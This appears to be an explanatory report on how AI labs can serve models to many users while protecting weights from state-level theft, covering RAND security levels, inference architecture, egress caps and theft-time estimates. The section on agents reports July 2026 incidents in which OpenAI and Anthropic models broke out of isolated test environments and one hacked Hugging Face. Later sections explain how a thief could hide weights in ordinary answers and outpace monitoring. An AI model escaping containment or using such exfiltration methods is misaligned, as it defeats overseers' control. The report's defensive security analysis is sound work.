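# Serving AI models to many users while protecting their weights from well-funded attackers

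## What the weights are, who might steal them, and why serving users makes protection harder

Model weight security is the protection of a trained AI model's weights against theft. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell the use of the models. A customer sends text over the internet, machines run the model on it, and an answer comes back. This leaves the weights on machines with a path to the outside world, where they are harder to protect from a foreign intelligence service that might want to steal them.

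### What a thief would get

A language model turns the user's words into numbers and multiplies them by very large tables of numbers called weights to predict the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The weights start out random, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

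Training a model costs a great deal, and copying one costs very little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that is the source of much of the field's vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference, the only part a thief pays for, at under half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures are old, but the argument would hold even if they were far off. A thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the plan of how the tables fit together, though RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

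A thief also escapes most of the safeguards. Some of these run on the company's own servers, such as filters that screen requests and answers, logs of who asked what, and controls for closing accounts, so a stolen copy doesn't include them. Others are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train them further, which can undo the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards protect the public only while the company controls every copy of the model, so theft can do more harm than lost revenue.

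A company also cannot take back a copy of its weights once it has leaked. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Some developers release their weights on purpose. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, run and adapt (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). Guarding a particular copy is pointless once the weights are public, so weight security concerns only closed models.

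Open models are useful here for another reason: outsiders can see how big they are. Developers measure a model by its parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights, and each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits. Eight bits make a byte. For a model with one trillion parameters the sum is short:

- at 16 bits each, 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- at 8 bits each, 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

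The 8-bit version rounds every number more coarsely, usually with a small loss of quality. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives the download size of Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model with one trillion parameters, as 958.52 gigabytes, close to the one terabyte expected at 8 bits. The model card of Moonshot AI's later *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 2.8 at 8. Outsiders have to estimate the size of closed models, and RAND's estimate for GPT-4 was also in the terabytes. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 makes a model cheaper to serve because it takes up less memory, but it also halves the amount of data a thief has to copy.

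### Who might come for them

RAND interviewed 32 people for its study, including government security specialists, staff of the leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. It used their answers to build a scale of five attacker classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level should stop attackers in the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study, kept the same classes and levels.

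| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
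| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less money but real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by states |
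| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a state that makes a cheap, half-hearted attempt counts as OC2 for that attempt. RAND thinks a system at SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop its attackers, but says only that someone could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5, the top level.

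To decide which protective measures each security level should include, RAND first listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, grouped into nine categories. These include stealing or guessing staff credentials, human intelligence (such as bribing or extorting employees, or placing a candidate in a job), and tampering with the equipment and software that a lab buys from others. Experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker class, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL3.

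RAND found real examples of successful attacks for most of the routes on its list, but these were mostly attacks on other targets, such as government files, source code and industrial plants. It is a reasonable inference that the same routes would work for stealing weights. The routes are also largely independent. A lab with excellent software security but careless hiring is still vulnerable to bribery, and a lab that guards its main copy of the weights can lose a spare copy that it guards less well.

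### Where criminals end and states begin

A lab that moves from SL3 to SL4 goes from defending against criminals and insiders to defending against governments. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's study, likewise describes SL4 and SL5 as the levels meant for defending against nation-states. OC4 attackers differ from OC3 attackers more in the kind of help they can call on than in their budgets. The budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. An OC4 operation has a state behind it, with legal cover at home and the ability to intercept communications. Besides hackers, it employs people trained to recruit agents and enter buildings.

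By the experts' scores, eight of the 38 routes are likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A lab could therefore meet SL3 in full without any measure aimed at those eight. RAND also expects state attackers to know of many unreported software flaws, so from SL4 upwards it does not trust software alone at the critical points and asks for hardware protections as well. It calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The gap between SL3 and the higher levels matters in practice because security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

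RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. States also reuse the tools they build, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to what one more attack costs an agency that already has the tools.

RAND's experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2, but less as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, including the strongest states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most operations by highly resourced states never become public, so public evidence will not settle the disagreement soon. For this reason, RAND suspects its estimates are too low. That seems right, but the secrecy also means that the upper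 half of the scale depends on the judgement of experts who cannot share their evidence.

### Why size protects weights and not ideas

Weights are only one of a lab's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are also worth stealing, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods alone halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

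Model weights are much larger than the research insights behind them. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design on which today's language models build, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, according to participants in the researchers' workshop. Reading a trillion weights aloud at one per second, without stopping, would take almost 32,000 years. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because no one can memorise them and they are harder to move out unnoticed than an idea.

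Because the weights are a huge file, a lab can keep them on a limited number of servers, ban them from laptops, and watch for any transfer big enough to contain them. It can do little of this for insights, which sit in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of the people who work with them every day. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list of attack routes to insights, they listed 44, including six new ones that hardly matter for weights, such as drawing an employee out in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including those through former employees and badly configured systems.

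Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in what the thief can do with them. The weights can be used immediately, without further research. An insight can help its new owner build every later model, but only if they already have the chips, data and engineers. A state with its own strong AI industry might well prefer the insight, while a group with a modest computing budget would have much more use for the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights, because the two differ in value and exposure. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a capable rival from learning the methods and training its own model.

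The size of the weights offers only limited protection. An ordinary hard drive holds several terabytes, so size makes theft harder mainly by making it conspicuous. A large transfer stands out only if someone is watching and such transfers are unusual, but a busy commercial service moves large amounts of data all day.

### The conflict

Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026, in the count of Bengio and colleagues. Revenue on that scale depends on four things that a strict security officer would take away:

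- **Many copies.** One set of machines can answer only so many requests at a time, so the company loads the weights again and again. Each copy is one more to guard.
- **Open connections.** Requests arrive from anywhere and answers have to go back. Any channel that carries answers out could carry other data.
- **Fast updates.** Engineers keep changing the software to make it cheaper and better, and with each change a flaw or a piece of hostile code can slip in.
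- **Partner companies.** Labs rent much of their computing power, which puts the weights in buildings where someone else hires the staff and buys the equipment.

RAND's own framework runs into this conflict. Its 2024 description of SL5 puts the weights on a network with no outside connection "except for production use", meaning the copies that serve customers. RAND wrote that the field needed more research on protecting those copies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre that would serve answers at SL5, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends this design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

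## How a model is served to millions of users, and what each step exposes

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the text travels to a data centre, passes an account check and safety filters, waits briefly for a free slot, and reaches a group of accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The answer goes back the same way. Only the accelerators need the weights, but they rely on other machines to receive questions and return answers, so a copy of the weights is a few network links away from anyone with an account.

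### From the gateway to the accelerators

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone connects to the outside world, the computing zone holds the accelerators, the storage zone holds models and data, and administrators run everything from the management zone.

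A request enters through a gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks the account, counts tokens, turns away users who send too much too fast, and forwards the other requests to a suitable server. This stage also includes the safety filters, which are often small models, and the logs of requests and answers. None of this requires the main model's weights, and a careful design keeps them well away from the gateway. But the gateway has to accept text from strangers, and prompts are longer and freer in form than the input to an ordinary web service. Guo and Tomlinson think this makes traditional access rules a poor fit. An intruder who took over the gateway would immediately get users' conversations and a position inside the network.

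Behind the gateway, a scheduler assigns each request to a server and decides which requests run together. It needs a connection to every server it manages, so a flaw in the scheduler can matter far more than a flaw in any one server.

Filters may check the answer before the gateway sends it back to the user, usually a few words at a time. Limits on outgoing data apply mainly to this return path.

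### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The accelerators handle a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt. Because all of the prompt's tokens are known in advance, the accelerators can process them together. For each token, they compute intermediate results that later tokens will need and store them in the key-value cache.

The second phase, decode, generates the answer one token at a time. Each token takes another pass through the model's weights, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes.

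Decode is slow because the accelerators must read the model's weights from memory for each new token. Suppose a one-terabyte model is spread evenly over eight accelerators, and each can read 8 terabytes per second from its own memory. Each accelerator holds 125 gigabytes of weights and needs about 0.016 seconds to read them all. One user could then get at most 64 tokens per second, and the circuits that do the multiplying would be idle most of the time.

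Batching uses those idle circuits. Once a chip has fetched a piece of the weights, it can apply that piece to the current token of 100 conversations almost as quickly as to one. The same server can then generate up to 6,400 tokens per second, at little more than a hundredth of the cost per token. Modern schedulers let a new request join the batch as soon as another finishes. This matters for security because strangers' requests run side by side on the same copy of the weights. A lab could give every cautious customer a private copy, but each token would cost many times more unless that customer had enough traffic to fill the batches.

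Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. This reduces how much has to be read from memory for each token, but different tokens use different parts of the model, so a large batch uses most of them. The whole model still has to be in memory.

Engineers commonly divide a model that is too big for one chip in one of two ways. They can cut every table of weights into strips, so that each chip does part of every step and the chips constantly exchange partial results. Or they can give each chip a run of consecutive steps, as on an assembly line, which needs less communication. In both cases the weights stay in place and only intermediate results move between chips. Each chip holds just a fraction of the model, but this does little to protect the weights. The chips usually sit in one eight-chip server under one operating system,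 and whoever controls the server can reach every chip.

### Why the weights lie unencrypted in memory

A lab can encrypt its weights on disk and in transit over the network. When a server starts up, it obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators' memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the server loads the weights only once. They then stay in memory, unchanged, and the server reads them for every token, perhaps over millions of requests.

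The chip has to multiply the weights' actual values, which encryption scrambles. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for models of this size. A chip could in principle decrypt each piece of the weights just before using it and then discard the decrypted copy, but on the example server it would have to decrypt up to 64 terabytes every second. Jain and colleagues judge the overhead of encrypting accelerator memory prohibitive.

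Keeping the weights outside the accelerators and loading them when needed doesn't work either. If the link between the server's main memory and each accelerator carried 64 gigabytes per second, moving 125 gigabytes would take about two seconds. The user would wait that long for every token, 125 times as long as before.

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that isolates a running program from the machine's owner. On current Nvidia chips, Jain and colleagues note, these features restrict access to the weights in memory but do not encrypt them. Encryption therefore protects the weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, but a commercial service runs its servers continuously and must rely on access controls to protect the weights in their memory.

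### Counting the copies

How many copies does a large service hold? The following sum assumes a one-terabyte model and servers with eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory:

- memory per server: 8 × 192 gigabytes = 1,536 gigabytes, or about 1.5 terabytes
- left over after loading the weights: about 0.5 terabytes, which goes mostly to the key-value caches
- copies on 100,000 accelerators: 100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500

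If a long conversation needs 5 gigabytes of cache, the spare half terabyte has room for about 100 of them at once. With less memory, the server would have to run smaller batches, and the cost per token would rise.

Larger models need more servers for each copy, so the same fleet holds fewer copies. Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, can stand in for a bigger model here:

| Model | Size of the weights | Fewest servers per copy | Copies on 100,000 accelerators |
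|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 1 | 12,500 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 2 | 6,250 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 2 | 6,250 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 5.6 terabytes | 4 | 3,125 |

A fleet of 100,000 accelerators is realistic by current standards. Anthropic rents a site in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of public filings by the investor site Augment. If all of those chips matched the example and served this one model, the site alone would hold 27,500 copies. The true number is probably much lower, because labs run several models and use some of their chips for research. Thousands of copies per company is a reasonable guess, not counting the encrypted files in each data centre's storage that the servers load the model from.

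A thief needs only one copy, so more copies mean more risk from local failures, such as a bribed technician or a badly configured server. If each copy had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being stolen this way in a given year, the chance of losing at least one of 12,500 copies would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^12,500, or about 12%. The number of copies matters much less for software flaws, because the servers run the same programs and a flaw that opens one of them probably opens them all. An attacker who knows of such a flaw does about as well against 100 copies as against 12,500. Cutting the number of copies therefore helps mainly against local failures.

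### Training in a few places, serving in many

Weights are much easier to defend during training than during serving. Jain and colleagues describe training clusters as few, fairly uniform and closely managed, with weights that change constantly. A copy stolen partway through training is an unfinished model. Serving puts a finished model on many kinds of hardware, often in buildings owned by cloud companies, and leaves it there for long periods.

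The contrast between training and serving is less sharp than it was. The largest training runs have begun to outgrow single sites, and Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together. These links give attackers a new target. Training also includes more and more inference, because models now improve partly by practising tasks, and each attempt requires running the model.

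Training doesn't require customer access, so a lab can cut a training cluster off from the public internet, slow down changes to its software and search everyone at the door without affecting users or losing sales, though researchers' work may slow. But serving uses the same weights that training produced. If a lab guards the training site to a very high standard and then copies the weights to thousands of less secure machines, it has protected the model only until its release.

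### What customers want, and what it adds

**Speed in many regions** is the usual reason for placing servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a server 16,000 kilometres away adds roughly 0.16 seconds to each round trip. Users will hardly notice this when a written answer takes ten seconds to appear, but the delay is more awkward in a spoken conversation, and an agent that makes 100 requests in a row loses 16 seconds. Each extra region adds a building, local staff and sometimes another government with legal power over the site. For ordinary text, speed in every region looks like one of the easier demands to refuse, although some customers need their data to stay in their own country.

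A lab that wants no queues needs enough machines for its busiest hour, and each of them needs the weights. If demand at that hour is twice the average, the lab needs twice as many machines as the average would require. Labs don't want expensive chips to stand idle at night, so they move machines between serving, training and other work. Guo and Tomlinson explain how data centres do this with virtual machines and containers, which divide shared hardware into separate compartments, and they warn that a hostile program may break out of its compartment. Capacity can also run short for months at a time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that rents capacity in a hurry has less time to check the buildings, equipment and staff.

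Peaks in demand also require moving the weights quickly. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, a new server can load a one-terabyte model in 20 seconds. This speed helps customers, but it means the internal network routinely carries whole copies of the model, which makes a suspicious transfer inside the data centre harder to distinguish from legitimate ones.

**Frequent updates** change the inference software as well as the model. This software must read the weights to work, so no permission system can block its access to them, and one bad release can expose every server that installs it. Some of the code comes from outside the company. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious component in the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building and running models. Guo and Tomlinson cite this case as a warning and recommend that a person give final approval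 before a model goes into production.

Software needs updates to stay secure, because known flaws remain in old versions. A lab that takes three months to approve an update will take just as long to approve a repair, unless it builds a faster route for repairs, which then needs guarding too.

A lab also keeps many engineers on call, because at this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and customers expect the service to be up at all hours. These engineers often work through a small management processor on each server's main board, which lets them restart the machine, change its settings and install low-level software remotely. This processor works independently of the server's operating system, so it can bypass protections that run there. Guo and Tomlinson list it among the serious risks to AI data centres. A lab could give its on-call engineers tools that only restart or replace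 a faulty server and cannot read its memory. Those tools would probably be enough for most faults, but unusual ones would take longer to diagnose, and the lab would have to accept some longer outages.

Labs let business customers adapt a model to their own data through **fine-tuning**, in which the customer uploads examples and the lab trains the model further on them. If this changes all the weights, each customer adds another full copy of the model that an attacker could steal. It is cheaper to leave the main model unchanged and train a small add-on, often less than a hundredth of its size, which the server applies only to that customer's requests. This avoids the extra copies, but the lab still has to train on files from outsiders, using machines that hold the weights. When customers share hardware, a chip that fails to clear its memory between jobs may also expose traces of one customer's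 data to the next.

Pictures, speech and video create two problems. Incoming files have to be decoded, and decoders are complex programs with a long history of security flaws. A lab can run them on separate machines that don't hold the weights, though this is somewhat slower. Outgoing media are harder to handle because of their size. A 1,000-token answer is about 5 kilobytes of text, while ten seconds of video at 5 megabits per second is more than 6 megabytes, over 1,000 times as much. A narrow outgoing channel that is enough for a text-only service is therefore too small for one that sends video.

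The newest demand is for **agents**, models that carry out long tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which only has to answer whoever contacted it, an agent needs to start its own connections to addresses nobody can list in advance, and it may read hostile text there. Guo and Tomlinson count agents among a data centre's insiders because they act on their own and have real access.

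Incidents in July 2026 showed how hard such connections are to control. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models had broken out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and were outside it for several days before the company realised, and Anthropic then found that several of its own models had also escaped supposedly sealed environments.

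Those were test environments, and OpenAI had removed its models' safeguards for the test, so the incidents are not direct evidence about commercial servers. A lab can also run an agent's model on the inference server and its browser and command line on another machine that holds no weights, with only requests and results passing between them. The inference server then needs no outbound connection to the internet. This protection depends on the barrier between the two machines, and a roughly similar barrier failed in July.

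### Why a lab cannot simply serve less

Serving fewer people would ease almost all of these problems, since a smaller service needs fewer machines, regions and staff, but the leading labs have strong reasons not to limit their users.

OpenAI announced on December 2, 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter. But its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Sources blamed the disappointing debut of the company's latest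 model. If a disappointing model makes customers spend less, a slower or less available service probably would too.

Anthropic is growing faster and is no freer to cut back. It earned $16.95 billion in the third quarter, up 1,127% in a year, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of this came from customers who pay for the tokens they use. By Rijo's account of its filing, the company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The payments are spread over many years and revenue may keep growing, but a lab with commitments like these still owes the money if it leaves half its machines switched off.

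If a lab can already sell every token its servers produce, a security measure that slows them by 10% costs it about 10% of its token revenue. For Anthropic, at the third-quarter pace, that would be up to $1.7 billion every three months.

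## Limiting how much data can leave the servers

An egress cap limits how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it writes. A one-terabyte model takes up as much space as 200 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A server that sends out only text needs little bandwidth, so if the cap is set just above legitimate traffic, the weights can leave over the network only slowly, even if an attacker fully controls the server. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, sending out one terabyte would take at least ten days.

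A cap on outgoing data still helps after intruders have broken in, whereas most security measures try to keep them out. This matters most against states, which are the most likely to get in. A cap also uses almost no computing power, so it doesn't reduce the number of tokens a lab can sell, though it does restrict the kinds of output.

### From a proposal to a working control

In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He hoped a cap on outgoing data could do more than delay theft of the weights. If everything a model ever writes for its users takes up less space than its weights, a lab could set the cap low enough to keep the weights from getting out during the model's commercial life.

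Greenblatt thought this possible because a lab with enormous demand for a model would do better to spend more on training a better one, which limits how much any one model writes. As an illustration, he imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth:

- output: 8 billion people × 100,000 tokens = 800 trillion tokens
- size after very strong compression, at 0.1 bits per token: 80 trillion bits, or 10 terabytes

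Together, those books would take up a tenth as much space as the weights. The model size and compression strength were both optimistic guesses. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would be useful without guaranteeing this.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, among more than 100 security measures. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It also reported that the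 work had helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among its notable security measures and said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but it gave no figure for the limit. It also said its protections are not meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. The August 2026 report still listed egress limits among ten controls, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions whether the limits would delay a thief by hours or by months.

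### Alarms and narrow cables

A lab can enforce a cap in software or in hardware. Anthropic's descriptions suggest that it uses software. A program measures the traffic, and the system raises an alarm or blocks the connection if the traffic looks abnormal. Staff can adjust such a limit within minutes when demand jumps or a new product launches. But an intruder who gains control of the program can raise the limit or silence the alarm. An alarm also helps only if someone reacts in time, and the fast links inside a data centre could transfer a terabyte in 20 seconds.

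Software commands cannot raise a limit built into hardware. Greenblatt proposed outgoing cables that physically cannot carry more than a low rate, so that copying the whole model would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed. He would add several independent counters, each reading the traffic through its own splitter in the optical fibre, with some made by a different manufacturing process in case the usual chips contain a hidden flaw. This is practical because counting bytes is simple enough for a small device that inspectors can check completely, which they could never do for the software that runs the model. The counters would miss information that an attacker sends through the timing of messages, but Greenblatt thinks designers can keep that leak negligible. The draft standard for SL5 also calls for a hardware limit.

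The drawback is that the cable's capacity is fixed. If demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, the cable has to carry twice the average, and a thief who fills it day and night can take out twice the normal daily traffic. A second device that enforces a daily limit would solve this by allowing short bursts but stopping the flow once the limit is reached. Growth is harder to accommodate, because when traffic outgrows the cable, customers have to wait until someone installs another.

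### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a formula for the time a theft would take under a cap. They assume that the attacker has already taken over a server that holds the weights but cannot carry anything out of the building. The provider limits outgoing traffic to what its users need and inspects it, so the attacker has to hide the data in ordinary-looking answers to accounts it controls. The time is then

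T = M · c / (E · N · s)

where

- T is the time in days
- M is the size of the model in bits
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression (1 means no compression)
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day
- s is the share of the bits in those answers that can carry hidden data

The theft takes T days, where T is the amount of data the thief has to move divided by the amount that gets out each day. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, it finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T.

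For M, Brown and colleagues take a model of roughly GPT-4's size, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. That makes 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume 100 million daily users and guess that an attacker could control at most 0.2% of them, or 200,000 accounts, before the activity became easy to spot. They set s at 0.1 and p at 0.1% per day. A user who receives only text gets about ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. Without compression, the theft takes

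2.88 × 10^13 ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days

The time falls steeply as the service adds other kinds of output. Each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it:

| What the average user receives per day | Bits per user per day (E) | Time to copy the weights (T) | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 0.25% |
| One image | 12.24 million | 118 days | 89% |
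| 30 minutes of speech | 242.64 million | 6 days | 99% |
| 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | under 4 hours | over 99.9% |

Allowing each user one image per day helps a thief as much as having 50 times as many accounts. Adding speech shortens the theft from about four months to less than a week. Launching a voice feature is therefore a major security decision, though a company would normally treat it as a product decision. Better monitoring could hardly make up for the faster theft. To have a 50% chance of catching it within six days, the defender would need an 11% chance of noticing it each day, which is 110 times what Brown and colleagues assume.

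All these times assume that the weights are stolen at full size. Experiments by Brown and colleagues, on models much smaller than commercial ones, suggest that compressing the weights would cut the times by a factor of 10 to 100. The researchers also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%.

The formula keeps p the same however much the thief takes, even though a thief who uses more accounts or hides more data in each answer should be easier to notice. N, s and p are also guesses, but every row uses the same ones, so the ratios between the rows are more reliable than the times themselves.

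### Why another estimate is one day

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) start from a much shorter estimate of about one day to steal a one-terabyte model from servers with 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic per day.

The gap between one day and 6,000 comes almost entirely from how much of the traffic Brown and colleagues assume a thief can use. The service in their example sends 100 million users 240,000 bits each per day, or 3 terabytes of text in total. A thief who could use all of it would have the 3.6-terabyte model in 1.2 days. But Brown and colleagues assume the thief can use only 0.2% of the users and 10% of the bits in those users' answers. That is one part in 5,000 of the traffic, so the theft would take 1.2 days × 5,000 = 6,000 days.

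One day is therefore the worst case, the shortest time in which any thief could take the weights over the network, and 6,000 days is an estimate for a thief who has to stay hidden. A real theft should fall in between. Using every outgoing bit would leave all customers without answers for 24 hours, which somebody would surely notice. A thief who could use a tenth of the traffic would need ten days. The 0.2% limit is a guess about fake accounts and would do little to slow a state that can intercept answers on their way to real customers, so a lab that wants protection from states should plan from the worst case.

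The amount of traffic is uncertain. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, bases the figure of a terabyte a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. OpenRouter handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg counts two bytes per token, assumes half the tokens are output, and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes he gives. Correcting this raises the estimate to 4 terabytes a day and shortens the worst case to six hours. However, output probably makes up less than half the tokens. A commenter on the post used OpenRouter's numbers to put the share at about 10%, which lowers the estimate to 0.8 terabytes a day.

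The same reader estimated that a large data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that leading models take up 1 to 10 terabytes. In the worst case, where all of that output carried stolen weights, copying out a model would take between about two and a half hours and ten days.

These figures rule out Greenblatt's original hope for any model with a mass market. Within days, such a model outputs more data than its weights contain, so any cap high enough for its normal output would eventually let an attacker extract the weights too. The hope is still realistic for a model with few users, whose total output might never come close to the size of its weights.

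### How long stolen weights stay useful

A delay is still worth a lot, because stolen weights lose value as other models catch up. Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed into three regimes:

- **Fast:** the theft is over before anyone can intervene.
- **Intermediate:** it takes days or weeks, so a response team has a chance to find it and stop it.
- **Slow:** it takes months or years, and the model may be outdated by the time the thief has all of it.

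The example server from the previous section writes up to 6,400 tokens per second, or about 2.8 gigabytes of text per day. If it could send out no more than that, a thief would need about a year to get a one-terabyte model out of it. With 10,000 such servers, each leaking a different part of the weights, the theft would take only 52 minutes. Since one software flaw can give an attacker access to all of them, a lab needs to cap a site's combined outgoing traffic as well as each server's.

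A well-chosen cap can move a theft from the fast regime to the intermediate one. To move it to the slow regime, the defender also has to reduce the share of traffic a thief can use, for instance by recomputing a sample of answers to check that they came from the model.

One yardstick for how long these limits should delay a theft is the time open models take to catch up with closed ones, which is some months for the best of them. Once an open model is as good as the stolen one, the thief has gained little that a free download would not provide. The gap may be smaller in some areas. One blogger, writing on ai.rud.is, considered the freely available GLM 5.3 about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation because of its hacking abilities. However, developers of open models could fall further behind or stop releasing their weights.

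Suppose the thief would have an equally good model in six months (180 days) without stealing one. To make theft pointless, the defender would have to limit the thief to less than 1/180 of the weights per day. For a one-terabyte model, that is 5.6 gigabytes a day, or about 0.6% of the traffic from a service that sends a terabyte daily. In Brown and colleagues' example, stealing the weights through a text-only service takes more than 16 years, which makes the theft worthless, while stealing them through a service with images takes 118 days and gives the thief a two-month advantage.

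Frequent releases help the defender, because a thief who is halfway through copying a model when its successor appears must either finish copying an outdated model or start again. But some thieves will still want the old model. If it is still in service, a private copy lets them search for its weaknesses undisturbed and then use what they find against the lab's customers.

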